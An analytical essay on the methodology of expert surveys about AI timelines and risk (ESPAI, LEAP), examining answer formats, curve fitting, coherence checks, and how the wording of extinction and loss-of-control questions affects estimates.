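The other large gap in 2023 was between answer formats. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the answers of those who were given years and asked for probabilities implied 34 years. This time both groups were asked about the same event, defined the same way. Grace and colleagues pooled the two groups and got 24 years, which gives the published date of 2047.

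Pooling the two formats hides that the choice of format changes the HLMI date by more than the 13 years it moved between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Format doesn't explain that shift, because both rounds assigned equal numbers of people to each format. Even the format that gave later dates produced 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022, and the date also moved significantly earlier among fixed-probabilities respondents alone. The evidence that the date moved earlier is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular year.

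The method of turning answers into curves adds its own uncertainty. Two numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, determine the gamma distribution that the team fits to each person's three answers. Its density at time *t* is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

A gamma curve has two parameters, so it generally can't match three answers exactly. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 60% within 40, reasoning that current methods will probably never succeed if they haven't within 20 years. The gamma curve that matches the first two answers has *k* ≈ 4.5 and *θ* ≈ 4.8, and it gives about 95% within 40 years. Any gamma curve with a lower figure at 40 years would miss at least one of the first two answers. Every gamma curve also approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent a belief that HLMI may never come.

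Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, had trouble fitting curves to people's forecasts. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI systems would have experiences of their own, such as pleasure or pain. They had planned to use gamma distributions, but these couldn't match all three of a respondent's answers. They instead tried four more flexible families of curves in turn, and accepted a curve only if it came within one year, or one percentage point, of every answer the person gave. The first family worked for 66% of respondents. None of the four worked for 109 people (8.9%), and the team left them out of the analyses that used curves.

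Teams also have to decide how to handle answers of "never". In 2023 Grace and colleagues recorded them as 100 million years and found that the exact figure didn't affect their results. Dreksler and colleagues dropped any year from 9999 onward. They also asked everyone for the probability that AI systems would never have subjective experience, and AI researchers gave a median of 10% and a mean of 29%. A person who puts 29% on "never" has no year by which the chance reaches 90%, but the survey's fixed-probabilities format required one. Dreksler and colleagues note that this may have made the answers earlier and less reliable.

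In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed ESPAI's data and stressed that fitting curves and combining them both involve judgment. He prefers a chart, reproduced in the LessWrong post *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*, that keeps experts' disagreement visible by showing the range of the middle half of experts along with the median response. His code is open source (AI Impacts, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*), so anyone who doubts one of these choices can try another.

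None of this explains why the formats disagree in the first place. The survey on subjective experience also used both, and Dreksler and colleagues report no significant difference between the resulting 50% dates. That sounds as if the format didn't matter, but their fitted curves for AI researchers show otherwise:

| By the year | Mean probability, fixed dates | Mean probability, fixed probabilities |
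|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 15% |
| 2050 | 49% | 52% |
| 2100 | 66% | 77% |

The two groups agree only around the middle. People asked for percentages gave more probability to the near future and less to the end of the century. Perhaps they avoided numbers close to 0% or 100%, or spread their answers across the scale because the question listed three dates. If ESPAI's respondents do the same, the formats could still give different 50% dates, because the curves for HLMI may cross at a probability other than 50%.

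A team could test whether respondents are choosing a low, a middling and a high number to fill three boxes by varying the list of years. ESPAI's HLMI question lists 10, 20 and 40 years, and a random half of respondents could instead see 20, 40 and 80. If people are filling the boxes this way, they will give a lower probability for 20 years when it comes first in the list than when it comes second. If the probability is the same in both lists, something else explains their answers.

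Another option is to ask the same person in both formats. Someone who said there is an even chance of HLMI within 17 years could later be asked how likely it is within 30 years. An answer of 40% would contradict the first answer. Switching formats could confuse people, so it would be best to try this with a small random group at the end of the survey.

### Checking whether answers fit together

That last question is an example of a *coherence check*, a test of whether one person's answers can all be true at once. The most basic check on a forecast is that its probabilities never fall as the timeframe gets longer. If HLMI has a 40% chance of being feasible within 10 years, it can't have a 30% chance within 20.

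Before fitting any curves, Dreksler et al. and Grace et al. both excluded forecasts that fell over time. In the 2023 ESPAI round, 206 of 2,752 people (about 7%) gave at least one such forecast, and these made up 555 of 17,793 answers (3%). In the 2022 round, 38 of 711 people gave at least one. Nearly everyone passes this check, but passing it doesn't show that a person understood the question.

Some respondents seem to have treated the three probabilities as shares of a whole. Asked about 10, 20 and 50 years, a person might answer 20%, 30% and 50%, meaning a 20% chance in the first decade, 30% in the second and 50% in the last three. The question asks for the chance by each date, so the answer should have been 20%, 50% and 100%. Because the numbers rise, they pass the check for falling forecasts, and the survey records a 50% chance by year 50 when the respondent meant 50% by year 20. Grace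 and colleagues removed answers that added up to 100%, but only if the same person had also given a falling forecast elsewhere. (Their appendix puts the number of such people at 67 in one place and 7 in another.) Anyone who made the mistake but never gave a falling forecast stayed in the data.

This mistake is natural only in the fixed-years format. In cases like this one it makes dates look later, so it may account for part of the difference between 17 and 34 years. Nobody knows how common it is. A follow-up question could show whether a respondent made it: "You gave 50% for 50 years from now. Does that mean you think there is a 50% chance it still won't be possible by then?" Someone who was dividing 100% among the dates will answer no.

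Patterns across respondents can also reveal misreading. In 2023 one question asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with only half as much of some input, such as funding or researcher effort. Far more people answered 0% or 100% than Grace and colleagues expected, and they suspect that some misunderstood the question. Halving the funding probably wouldn't have prevented all progress, so some people who answered 100% may have thought the question was about removing the funding altogether.

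Discarding incoherent answers also wastes information. Survey software can detect a falling forecast as soon as someone enters it, and could display the three numbers and ask whether they are right. Respondents who mistyped could correct their answers, and those who misunderstood the question could try again. The team would still need to publish the number of corrections, because a question that confuses 7% of a highly numerate population probably needs rewriting.

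A coherence check can't detect a misreading that a respondent applies consistently. Someone who takes FAOL to mean adoption can give three rising probabilities that fit a smooth curve perfectly. But a respondent whose forecast fits no curve is not necessarily confused. Someone who thinks HLMI will arrive within a decade or not at all could reasonably answer 50%, 50% and 50%.

### The costs of asking more

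Adding five minutes of clarifying questions for everyone would risk lowering the completion rate. ESPAI's respondents took a median of about 16 minutes in 2023, and 95% of them finished. The researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' survey took a median of 30 minutes, and 86% finished, though length may not be the reason for the difference. A clarifying question can go to a random sample instead, since 400 respondents are enough to estimate the share who hold an interpretation to within about five percentage points.

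Follow-ups can also suggest reasons that respondents hadn't considered. Someone who never thought about licensing may choose "laws that protect some jobs" from a list because it sounds like a good reason. To limit this, the team can give half the group an empty text box instead of a list, and include "I didn't think about it" among the options for the rest. Written answers take more work to analyze because somebody has to sort them into categories, as Grace and colleagues did with the last occupations. If the two halves give similar reasons in similar proportions, the list probably isn't leading people.

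Clarifying questions should come after the original answer, on a page from which respondents can't go back and change it. Otherwise these questions can change the answer they are meant to explain, which makes comparisons with earlier rounds unreliable.

Some follow-ups pose a harder problem because they prompt respondents to think in ways that most researchers haven't. Only 7.6% of ESPAI's 2023 respondents had thought a great deal about when HLMI might arrive, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that people who have thought little about a subject may give unstable answers. Someone who has just had to reconcile an HLMI date with a FAOL date has thought about it more than most of the field, so their revised answer no longer represents what AI researchers in general believe.

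The original answers are therefore the right ones for describing opinion in the field. The revised ones may be better evidence about the future, but no one has shown that they are more accurate, and some people will change a date only because the software pointed out a discrepancy. Publishing both would at least show which dates people change. If most people move FAOL earlier to match HLMI, that would support Mowshowitz's view that 2047 was the real forecast. If most move HLMI later, the survey's most quoted date is earlier than researchers would give on reflection.

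## Asking for the probability of a catastrophe

ESPAI asks about catastrophe in two places. One is the question about the five long-run outcomes of HLMI, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end of the survey, each respondent also gets one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts assigns these at random:

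- The general wording asks about "future AI advances causing" that outcome.
- The control wording asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" it.
- The century wording is the general one with "within the next 100 years" added.

| Round | Question | Answers | Mean | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | General | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| 2023 | Control | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
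| 2023 | Century | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| 2023 | "Extremely bad", given HLMI | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |
| 2024 | General | – | 18.3% | 10% | – |
| 2024 | All three extinction wordings | 1,489 | 18.2% | 10% | 51% |

The 2023 means for the three extinction wordings come from Mowshowitz's review, and the other 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues. For 2024, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives results for the general wording and for the three wordings pooled. The pooled median comes from *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published on the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

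Respondents gave the century wording a lower probability than the general one, which is consistent because it covers less. Dividing the century mean by the general mean suggests that they place about nine-tenths of the risk within the next hundred years. The answers to the control wording are harder to explain.

### A narrower event with a higher estimate

Losing control of AI systems is one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet in 2023 the median answer was 10% when the question asked about loss of control and 5% when it asked about AI advances in general. The 2022 round, with about 150 people per wording, had the same medians.

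Mowshowitz asked whether this was the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of rating a specific event as more likely than a general one that includes it. He compared it to thinking that a woman is more likely to be both a librarian and a feminist than to be a librarian. But the survey doesn't show that any individual made this mistake, because each respondent saw only one wording.

The difference is also smaller than it looks from the medians. The share of people who gave at least 10% was four points higher with the control wording, with a margin of error of nearly five points. The means differ by 3.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points if individual answers have a standard deviation of about 25 points. The wording therefore probably had a modest effect.

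Naming a cause may make the event easier to imagine. A researcher who reads "future AI advances" has to think of a way for them to end humanity, and may write 1% if nothing convincing comes to mind. The question about losing control supplies a way. Mowshowitz left open whether mentioning loss of control biases people or makes them consider something they had been ignoring. In the first case, answers to the question about losing control are too high, and in the second, answers to the general question are too low.

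To find out, a survey team would have to put both wordings to the same people, several pages apart and with no way to go back. It could randomly divide 1,200 respondents into three groups of 400:

- One group answers the general wording and then the control wording.
- One group answers them in the opposite order.
- One group answers the general wording twice.

The repeated question measures how much answers vary by chance. Someone who is unsure might write 5% and ten minutes later 10% without committing any fallacy. If 15% of people give a higher number when they see the same question again, a similar share might do so when the wording changes. The fallacy can therefore explain only the excess over 15% in the share of people who gave a higher number after seeing the general wording followed by the control wording.

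If loss of control hadn't occurred to many respondents, those who read the control wording first should give higher answers to the general question than those who read the general wording first, and few of them should rate the specific event as more likely than the general one. If the detail only inflates the estimate for the specific event, the general answers should be about the same in either order, and many people in both groups should rate the specific event as more likely.

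The software could then show people any contradiction: "You gave a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment through loss of control, and 5% to the same outcome from AI advances of any kind. Would you like to change either number?" People who raise the general number had probably overlooked something, while those who lower the loss-of-control number were probably influenced by the detail in that question. Some may keep both because they took "AI advances" to mean something narrower, such as new weapons.

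Answers to a different pair of questions already provide some evidence that individuals are inconsistent. Nearly everyone who answered the general wording had also answered the question about HLMI. AI Impacts chose this group at random, so its mean for an extremely bad outcome should have been close to the overall mean of 9%. The same people gave extinction or severe disempowerment an average probability of 16.2%, although this sounds like only part of what "extremely bad" covers. Some of them must therefore have given the narrower outcome a higher probability than the broader one.

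The HLMI question does assume that HLMI will exist, and the extinction question doesn't. But this can't explain much of the gap. Suppose HLMI has a 90% chance of ever being built, and *q* is the chance that AI causes the catastrophe if HLMI is never built:

0.162 = 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × q, so q = 0.81

Hardly anyone can think that AI too weak to count as HLMI has an 81% chance of ending or permanently disempowering humanity. More plausibly, some respondents consider disempowerment "on balance bad" rather than "extremely bad". The format could matter too, since respondents divide 100% among five outcomes in the HLMI question but enter a single probability in the extinction question. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymized answers, so anyone can count how many people gave the higher number on the extinction question.

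Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the extinction questions as mostly consistent and close to those about extremely bad outcomes. Mowshowitz calls the numbers a direct contradiction. Three of the four medians are 5%, which supports Grace and colleagues, but the means range from 9% to 19.4%, which supports Mowshowitz.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes the broader objection that framing a question around extinction is itself suggestive. The existing data could test part of this. In 2023, about half of the respondents rated more ordinary risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey had mentioned extinction. If mentioning extinction makes people dwell on it, those respondents should have given lower probabilities for an extremely bad outcome than the other half.

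### Why the median jumps from 5% to 10%

Between 2023 and 2024, the mean answer to the general wording rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, while the median rose from 5% to 10%. The median alone could give the impression that researchers had become twice as worried.

The median can double this easily because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, almost nobody answers 7%. People choose round numbers, and the median is whichever round number the middle respondent chose. Here is an invented group of 100 people, before and after four of them change their answer from 5% to 10%:

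| Answer | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 30 | 30 |
| 5% | 23 | 19 |
| 10% | 20 | 24 |
| 20% or more | 27 | 27 |
| **Median** | **5%** | **10%** |

The number of people answering 10% or more has risen from 47 to 51. The median has doubled, while the mean has increased by only 0.2 percentage points.

The real results are similar. The 47% and 51% in the example match the 2023 results for the general and control wordings. Across all three wordings in 2023, weighted by the number of answers, 46.5% of people gave a probability of 10% or more, and the mean was 16.6%. The pooled figures for 2024 are 51% and 18.2%. If both rounds used a similar mix of wordings, the share giving 10% or more rose by 4.5 points, with a margin of error of about three points. So researchers' answers probably did rise, but the 2024 mean was only about a tenth higher than the 2023 mean.

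A median can also stay the same while opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

One remedy is to treat each round answer as standing for a range. Someone who writes 5% might mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%, and someone who writes 10% anything from 7.5% to 15%. The *interpolated median* then estimates where in its range the middle person falls:

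interpolated median = L + w × (0.5 − B) / f

Here *L* is the bottom of the range containing the middle respondent, *w* is the width of that range, *B* is the share of respondents below the range, and *f* is the share within it. In the example, the interpolated median rises from 6.8% to 7.8%. This is consistent with Mowshowitz's guess that the real median in 2023 was about 8%. The interpolated median depends somewhat on the ranges' endpoints, so a team should publish those too.

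Survey teams should also report the share of people at or above several thresholds, such as 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. They need to state whether each threshold includes answers exactly equal to it, because many are. In the text of their paper, Grace and colleagues report that 51% of people shown the control wording gave a probability "greater than 10%", but in an appendix chart they give that figure for 10% or higher. The chart must be right, because the median would be above 10% if more than half had answered above 10%, and it was not. A threshold of 7% or 15% would avoid the problem, because few people give those numbers.

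The mean doesn't jump in the same way, but it depends heavily on the most worried respondents. According to Portfolio, 26% of respondents in 2024 gave a probability of at least 25%. About half gave one below 10%. If those below 10% averaged 3%, and those from 10% up to 25% averaged 13%, the most worried 26% must have averaged about 52% for the overall mean to be 18.2%. They would then account for almost three-quarters of the mean. Reporting only that "researchers put the risk at 18%" would hide how many of them put it much lower.

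Asking respondents to choose from ranges makes their answers less precise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used ranges, and the median answer before the event was 40% to 60%, so nobody can tell whether the median respondent would have written 41% or 59%. It is better to let people type any number and then publish a chart of all the answers.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

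*Forecasting existential risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues' report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, describes a much larger effect of question format. The researchers asked college graduates, who were not experts on AI, for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. People who answered in percent gave a median of 5%, or 1 in 20. Others first saw the odds of unlikely events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million.

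That is 750,000 times lower. If AI researchers react the same way, the 5% in ESPAI depends mostly on the survey having asked for a percentage. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, but think that knowledge of AI and training in mathematics may make researchers less susceptible.

Grace gives several reasons in AI Impacts' FAQ for doubting that the experiment undermines ESPAI:

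- Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more. If 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear what those answers mean. It would also be strange if many people truly believed in risks above 10% but hardly anyone believed in a risk of about 5%.
- As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. Even if it turns out to be common, the lower answers may not be the more reliable ones.
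- People who think about AI risk for a long time will come across other unlikely events, and should lower their estimates if such comparisons matter. But respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

She suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% should be tiny fractions of a percent, but changing them would not change the median and would barely affect the mean.

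Her point about whole numbers is evidence against the idea that people are rounding up a tiny number they already have in mind. But respondents may not have any number in mind. Someone who thinks only that extinction is "unlikely but possible" might answer 5% on a scale from 0 to 100, and 1 in a million after reading about lightning, without having rounded one to get the other.

The point about people who have thought a lot about the subject is weaker, because worry may have led them to think about it, as Grace and colleagues mention. Grace seems right to be unsure which answers are more reliable. Seeing the odds of a lightning strike helps people picture small probabilities, but it also suggests that the right answer is small.

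Karger and colleagues' experiment changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which of them lowered the estimates. AI Impacts could separate the two by giving researchers one of four versions:

| | No examples | Examples first |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer in percent** | The present ESPAI question | Tests the examples alone |
| **Answer as "1 in X"** | Tests the format alone | The version that produced 1 in 15 million |

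The examples should also vary between respondents. Some people could see only very unlikely events, and others could see a range that includes the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a given number on a die. If the answers follow the examples, respondents are treating the examples as hints. Even an effect a thousandth as large as the one among college graduates would cut the median from 5% to well below 1%, which should be clear with 100 people per version.

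Until someone runs that experiment, answers in words are a partial check. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 46% of respondents thought one scenario involving powerful AI with the wrong goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 43% thought so of another. These scenarios include disasters short of extinction, and some people might be that concerned about a 1-in-15-million event because the stakes are so high, but few would be. It therefore seems unlikely that most researchers privately think the risk is that small, but many of them might write 0.5% instead of 5% if the question looked different.

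### Splitting the outcome

Even a stable 10% would not show how likely respondents think each outcome is. One person might give extinction 9% and disempowerment 1%, and another the reverse, and both would answer 10%. Grace acknowledges this limitation. AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover anything that would effectively be the end of humanity. She thinks the share for literal extinction may be low, because some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those.

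There is also reason to expect the two probabilities to differ, because permanent disempowerment doesn't require anyone to die. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines extinction as the point when no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive, and points out that the collapse of civilization need not lead to it. People live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so if the world's institutions were destroyed, something further would have to kill the survivors.

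The following questions would separate the outcomes:

1. "What is the probability that by the end of 2100 no humans will be alive, with AI as a main cause?"
2. "What is the probability that at the end of 2100 humans will be alive, but AI will have left them permanently unable to decide their own future, even if they all agreed on what to do?"
3. "What is the probability that neither of these will have happened by the end of 2100, but AI will have caused the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population?"

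These outcomes can't overlap, so a respondent's three probabilities add up to the total chance of a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute used the 10% threshold in a question it asked in late spring 2026, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reprint. A numeric threshold is useful because people use "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe. An expert could expect several such events and still think extinction very unlikely.

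Splitting the outcome into three parts may raise the total, for the same reason that naming loss of control may have raised the answers to the control wording. A random half of respondents should give the total first and then the parts, while the other half give only the parts. If the second group's parts add up to more than the first group's total, the list is making people more worried or reminding them of dangers they had left out.

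The time limit matters as much. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives his time limit as "within the next decade" in its text but "this decade" in its summary. This decade had at most about four years left. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be only about 4% over four.

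Other well-known estimates also differ in their conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving and Williams could give these different numbers even if they agreed completely about the danger.

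A survey can ask the extinction question for two dates, such as 2035 and 2100, and for "at any time". It should also tell respondents what to assume: "Take into account whatever laws, safety research and slowdowns you actually expect, and do not assume that HLMI will be built." A team interested in what regulation might achieve could ask a separate group to suppose that governments pass no new laws.

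The cause is best left until after the probability, so that the list of causes can't influence it. A respondent who gave extinction more than 0% could be asked to divide that number among:

- people deliberately using AI to kill
- AI systems acting against the wishes of the people who run them
- a war or accident in which AI played a part but neither of the above applies
- some other cause, which the respondent describes

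Multiplying each share by the person's probability of extinction gives a probability for each cause. If someone puts extinction at 4% and assigns three-quarters of it to uncontrolled AI systems, their probability of extinction through loss of control is 3%. No cause's probability can exceed the total, so respondents can't commit the conjunction fallacy in this format. Researchers therefore can't use these answers to tell whether people would otherwise have committed it, and the within-person test would need respondents who hadn't seen these questions.

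AI Impacts could put these questions to a few hundred randomly chosen respondents, but it would still need to give the original general wording to a separate group. If everyone got the new questions, a lower estimate in the next round could come from the new definitions as easily as from a change of opinion.

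## Asking what kind of future respondents expect

Two researchers could both expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2045 but disagree about what life will then be like, and anyone who saw only their dates would think they agreed. One might expect a world like today's, but with more money and free time. Machines would do most of the work, but people would still run governments and companies, and anyone who wanted a human teacher could hire one. The other might expect machines to run the companies, ministries and laboratories, while people live on whatever the machines or their owners let them have.

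A government would work on taxes and pensions if it believed the first researcher, but if it believed the second, it would worry now, while people still have a say, about who controls the machines. Mowshowitz wondered what 2048 or 2057 looks like to respondents who expect HLMI in 2047, and suspected they had chosen not to think about it too hard. He also wanted to know how researchers would describe a world where machines do all the work.

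A stricter definition of HLMI doesn't show what kind of future respondents expect. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the team changed the definition for that round, partly because it feared that people in earlier surveys had taken HLMI to mean a fairly low level of performance. The new wording specifies what the machines can do, but not what anyone does with them.

### Four ways to ask

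| Method | What it measures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Free text that readers sort into categories | What comes to mind without prompting | Answers are short or vague, and readers may sort them differently |
| Interviews | The reasons behind a picture, and how it holds up under questioning | Few people take part, and the interviewer's wording can steer them |
| A choice among written scenarios | Which of several whole worlds seems closest | Each scenario bundles many claims, and none may fit |
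| A rating scale of impact | How large the change will be | It leaves out what changes, and for whom |

ESPAI already has one free-text question, in which AI Impacts (2022) asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The answers were easy to sort, because most people write a job title and the US government publishes a list of occupational categories. A description of a whole society is much harder to sort, and its omissions are hard to interpret. Someone who writes three sentences about cheap energy and never mentions elections may expect elections to continue, expect them to end, or not have thought about them.

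Reading free-text answers also takes time. In the first three waves of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute collected 1.7 million words of explanation from its panelists. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 113 hours to read it all once. The institute has also used free text in a way that takes less work, to generate better closed questions. It asked panelists to list the cognitive limitations of AI, then turned the most common replies into a forecasting question for the next wave.

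Respondents can answer scenarios and rating scales in a minute or two, and a team can repeat them word for word for years. But these questions can only reveal differences that their designers thought of, so a team that starts with them may never learn that its respondents disagree about something else.

### The years after HLMI

ESPAI's organizers have asked about the world after HLMI mainly by asking how fast it changes. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the exact wording, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the next round's questions as nearly identical. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then give probabilities for two developments. The medians were the same in both rounds:

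| Development | Within two years of HLMI | Within thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological improvement speeds up dramatically, "e.g. by a factor of ten" | 20% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The only figure that differs from 2016 is the 60%, which was then 50%. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers brought HLMI itself closer while hardly changing their view of what follows it. (Medians of round numbers can hide small shifts, as they do for extinction.)

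Mowshowitz rejects the 10% figure. He also finds it obvious that technological progress would speed up tenfold once machines did everything better than people, unless people were wise enough to leave HLMI mostly unused.

There are readings on which the answers are consistent. One of them concerns the hardest task. Measure the machines' advantage at a task by how many times more cheaply they do it than an equally good human. HLMI arrives when the advantage exceeds 1 at every task, so on that day it is only just above 1 at the hardest task, even if it is 1,000 at arithmetic. AI Impacts' wording counts machines as vastly better if they are "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". Suppose that "vastly cheaper" means ten times cheaper, and that the advantage at the hardest task doubles every *d* years. Then

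time from HLMI to a tenfold advantage = d × log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 × d

The advantage has to double about every seven months to reach that point within two years, but only every nine years to reach it within thirty. Someone could reasonably think the first is unlikely and the second is more likely than not, which is roughly what 10% and 60% mean.

This only partly answers Mowshowitz. He argues that a machine built so differently from a person would not be only slightly better than people at everything. For most tasks he must be right, because machines would have overtaken people at them long before HLMI. A profession also consists of many tasks, so a machine that is barely better than people at one of them and far better at the rest would probably be far better at the job.

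Another reading distinguishes what machines can do from what people use them for. HLMI only has to be feasible, but technology speeds up only when machines are actually doing research. Even if a machine costs less than a human researcher, there may not be enough chips to run ten million copies. Drug trials and new factories also take time, however clever the planner. These shortages and delays would be enough to make the first two years slow, even without Mowshowitz's "wisdom".

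This reading also explains why respondents think a dramatic speed-up in technological progress is more likely than vastly better machines. A huge number of machines, each slightly better than a good scientist, could speed up progress tenfold even if none were vastly better than people.

ESPAI's respondents also rated an argument that AI doing nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. The median answer was "about even chance", and in 2022, 54% of respondents rated the argument at least that likely to be broadly correct. Even odds for a period of up to five years are consistent with 20% for two years and 80% for thirty. But accepting an argument about what *could* happen is easier than forecasting that it will, so the consistency between these answers isn't strong evidence of careful thought.

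Overall, the 20% for a speed-up within two years is easy to defend and the 10% for vastly better machines is not. Two follow-up questions would help to tell a considered answer from a careless one:

- "When HLMI first becomes feasible, how many times cheaper than people will machines be at a typical job? At the job they find hardest?"
- "Two years after HLMI becomes feasible, what share of the world's research will machines be doing?"

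If respondents picture a narrow lead, those who give a small number for the hardest job should be the ones who doubt that machines will soon be vastly better. If they expect slow adoption, those who give a small share of research should be the ones who doubt the speed-up. If neither pattern appears, many respondents probably answered without picturing HLMI at all.

### What "neutral" could mean

ESPAI's five-way question about the long-run outcome of HLMI produced these results in 2022:

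| Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 24% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 14% |

The mean probability given to "extremely good" is more than twice the median, so a minority of very optimistic respondents must be raising the mean. Individuals are also unsure. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome.

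The middle option, a neutral outcome, is the strangest. In 2023 academics and industry researchers both gave it a median probability of 20%, as did respondents in each region that Grace and colleagues compared. Mowshowitz says a neutral outcome makes "absolutely no sense" for machines that do everything better than people. The only way he can imagine it happening is if somebody builds HLMI, uses it to stop anyone else from building it, and otherwise leaves the world alone.

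"Neutral" has other possible meanings, though:

- People barely use HLMI, and life goes on much as before.
- It brings enormous benefits and enormous harms that roughly cancel.
- Some countries or classes gain a great deal and others lose as much.
- The respondent has no idea.

Almost nothing changes under the first meaning and almost everything under the next two. The last meaning may be common, because the survey software required an answer to this question and there was no "don't know" option. Someone who sees an even chance of paradise and ruin should put 50% on each extreme, but might average the two and put 100% on "neutral".

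A team could show these four meanings to everyone who gives "neutral" at least 10%, and ask which comes closest. In the long run, it would be better to ask separately about the size and direction of change: "How different will most people's lives be from today's?" and then "Will they be better or worse?" A respondent who expects huge gains and huge losses would answer "very different" and "about the same overall", which would distinguish that view from business as usual.

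### Rating the size of the change

In LEAP's Technological Richter Scale question, panelists compare the size of AI's impact by 2040 with that of past technologies. The scale runs from a "technology of the year", such as the VCR, through a "technology of the century", such as electricity or the automobile, to a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press. The median expert chose "technology of the century".

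Experts gave a 63% chance that AI will reach at least that level, and a 32% chance that it will match or exceed a technology of the millennium. They gave a 15% chance that it will have no more impact than the VCR. If all three figures are averages, we can subtract them to get the whole distribution:

| AI's impact by 2040 | Experts' probability |
|---|---|
| Technology of the year or less | 15% |
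| Between the year and the century | 22% |
| Technology of the century | 31% |
| Technology of the millennium or more | 32% |

Experts' views are far less settled than the phrase "comparable to electricity" suggests. Members of the public gave AI only a 43% chance of reaching at least the level of electricity.

Familiar examples are easier to grasp than a scale from 1 to 10, and the institute can reuse them to see whether opinions change between waves. But electricity has had well over a century to change how people live, while the question only covers AI up to 2040. Some panelists may compare AI in 2040 with electricity today, and others with electricity fifteen years after the first power stations, which is a much lower standard.

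The scale is also a poor measure of whether panelists expect AI's effects to be good or bad. The institute says the question is about AI's *net* impact on humanity. A panelist who expects great benefits and equally great harms could choose the VCR because the two cancel out, or the printing press because both are so large. The two researchers who answered 2045 could both choose "technology of the millennium".

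### LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP has also given its panelists three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labeled slow, moderate and rapid progress. The descriptions cover what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability counts only if AI has it reliably and the computing costs no more than a suitable professional's 2025 pay for the same working time.

In the slow scenario, AI can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person about eight hours. It can also resolve most customer complaints, plan a family vacation and write a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major label's. Some household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. Almost all scientific breakthroughs still come from human-run laboratories. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days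 or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

In November 2025, a critic objected that the slow scenario already assumes a great deal of progress, which left no option for panelists who expected less. The critic later added that forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, did not expect comparable household robots until 2032. A co-author of the LEAP report replied that panelists pick the *best match*, so "slow" also covers anything slower. The co-author also said that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

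If people disagree that much about the AI of 2025, some of their disagreement about 2030 is about the present. The institute had tested versions with a section on current abilities, but it also had to consider the burden on its panelists. One extra question, about which scenario best matches AI today, would take them a few seconds.

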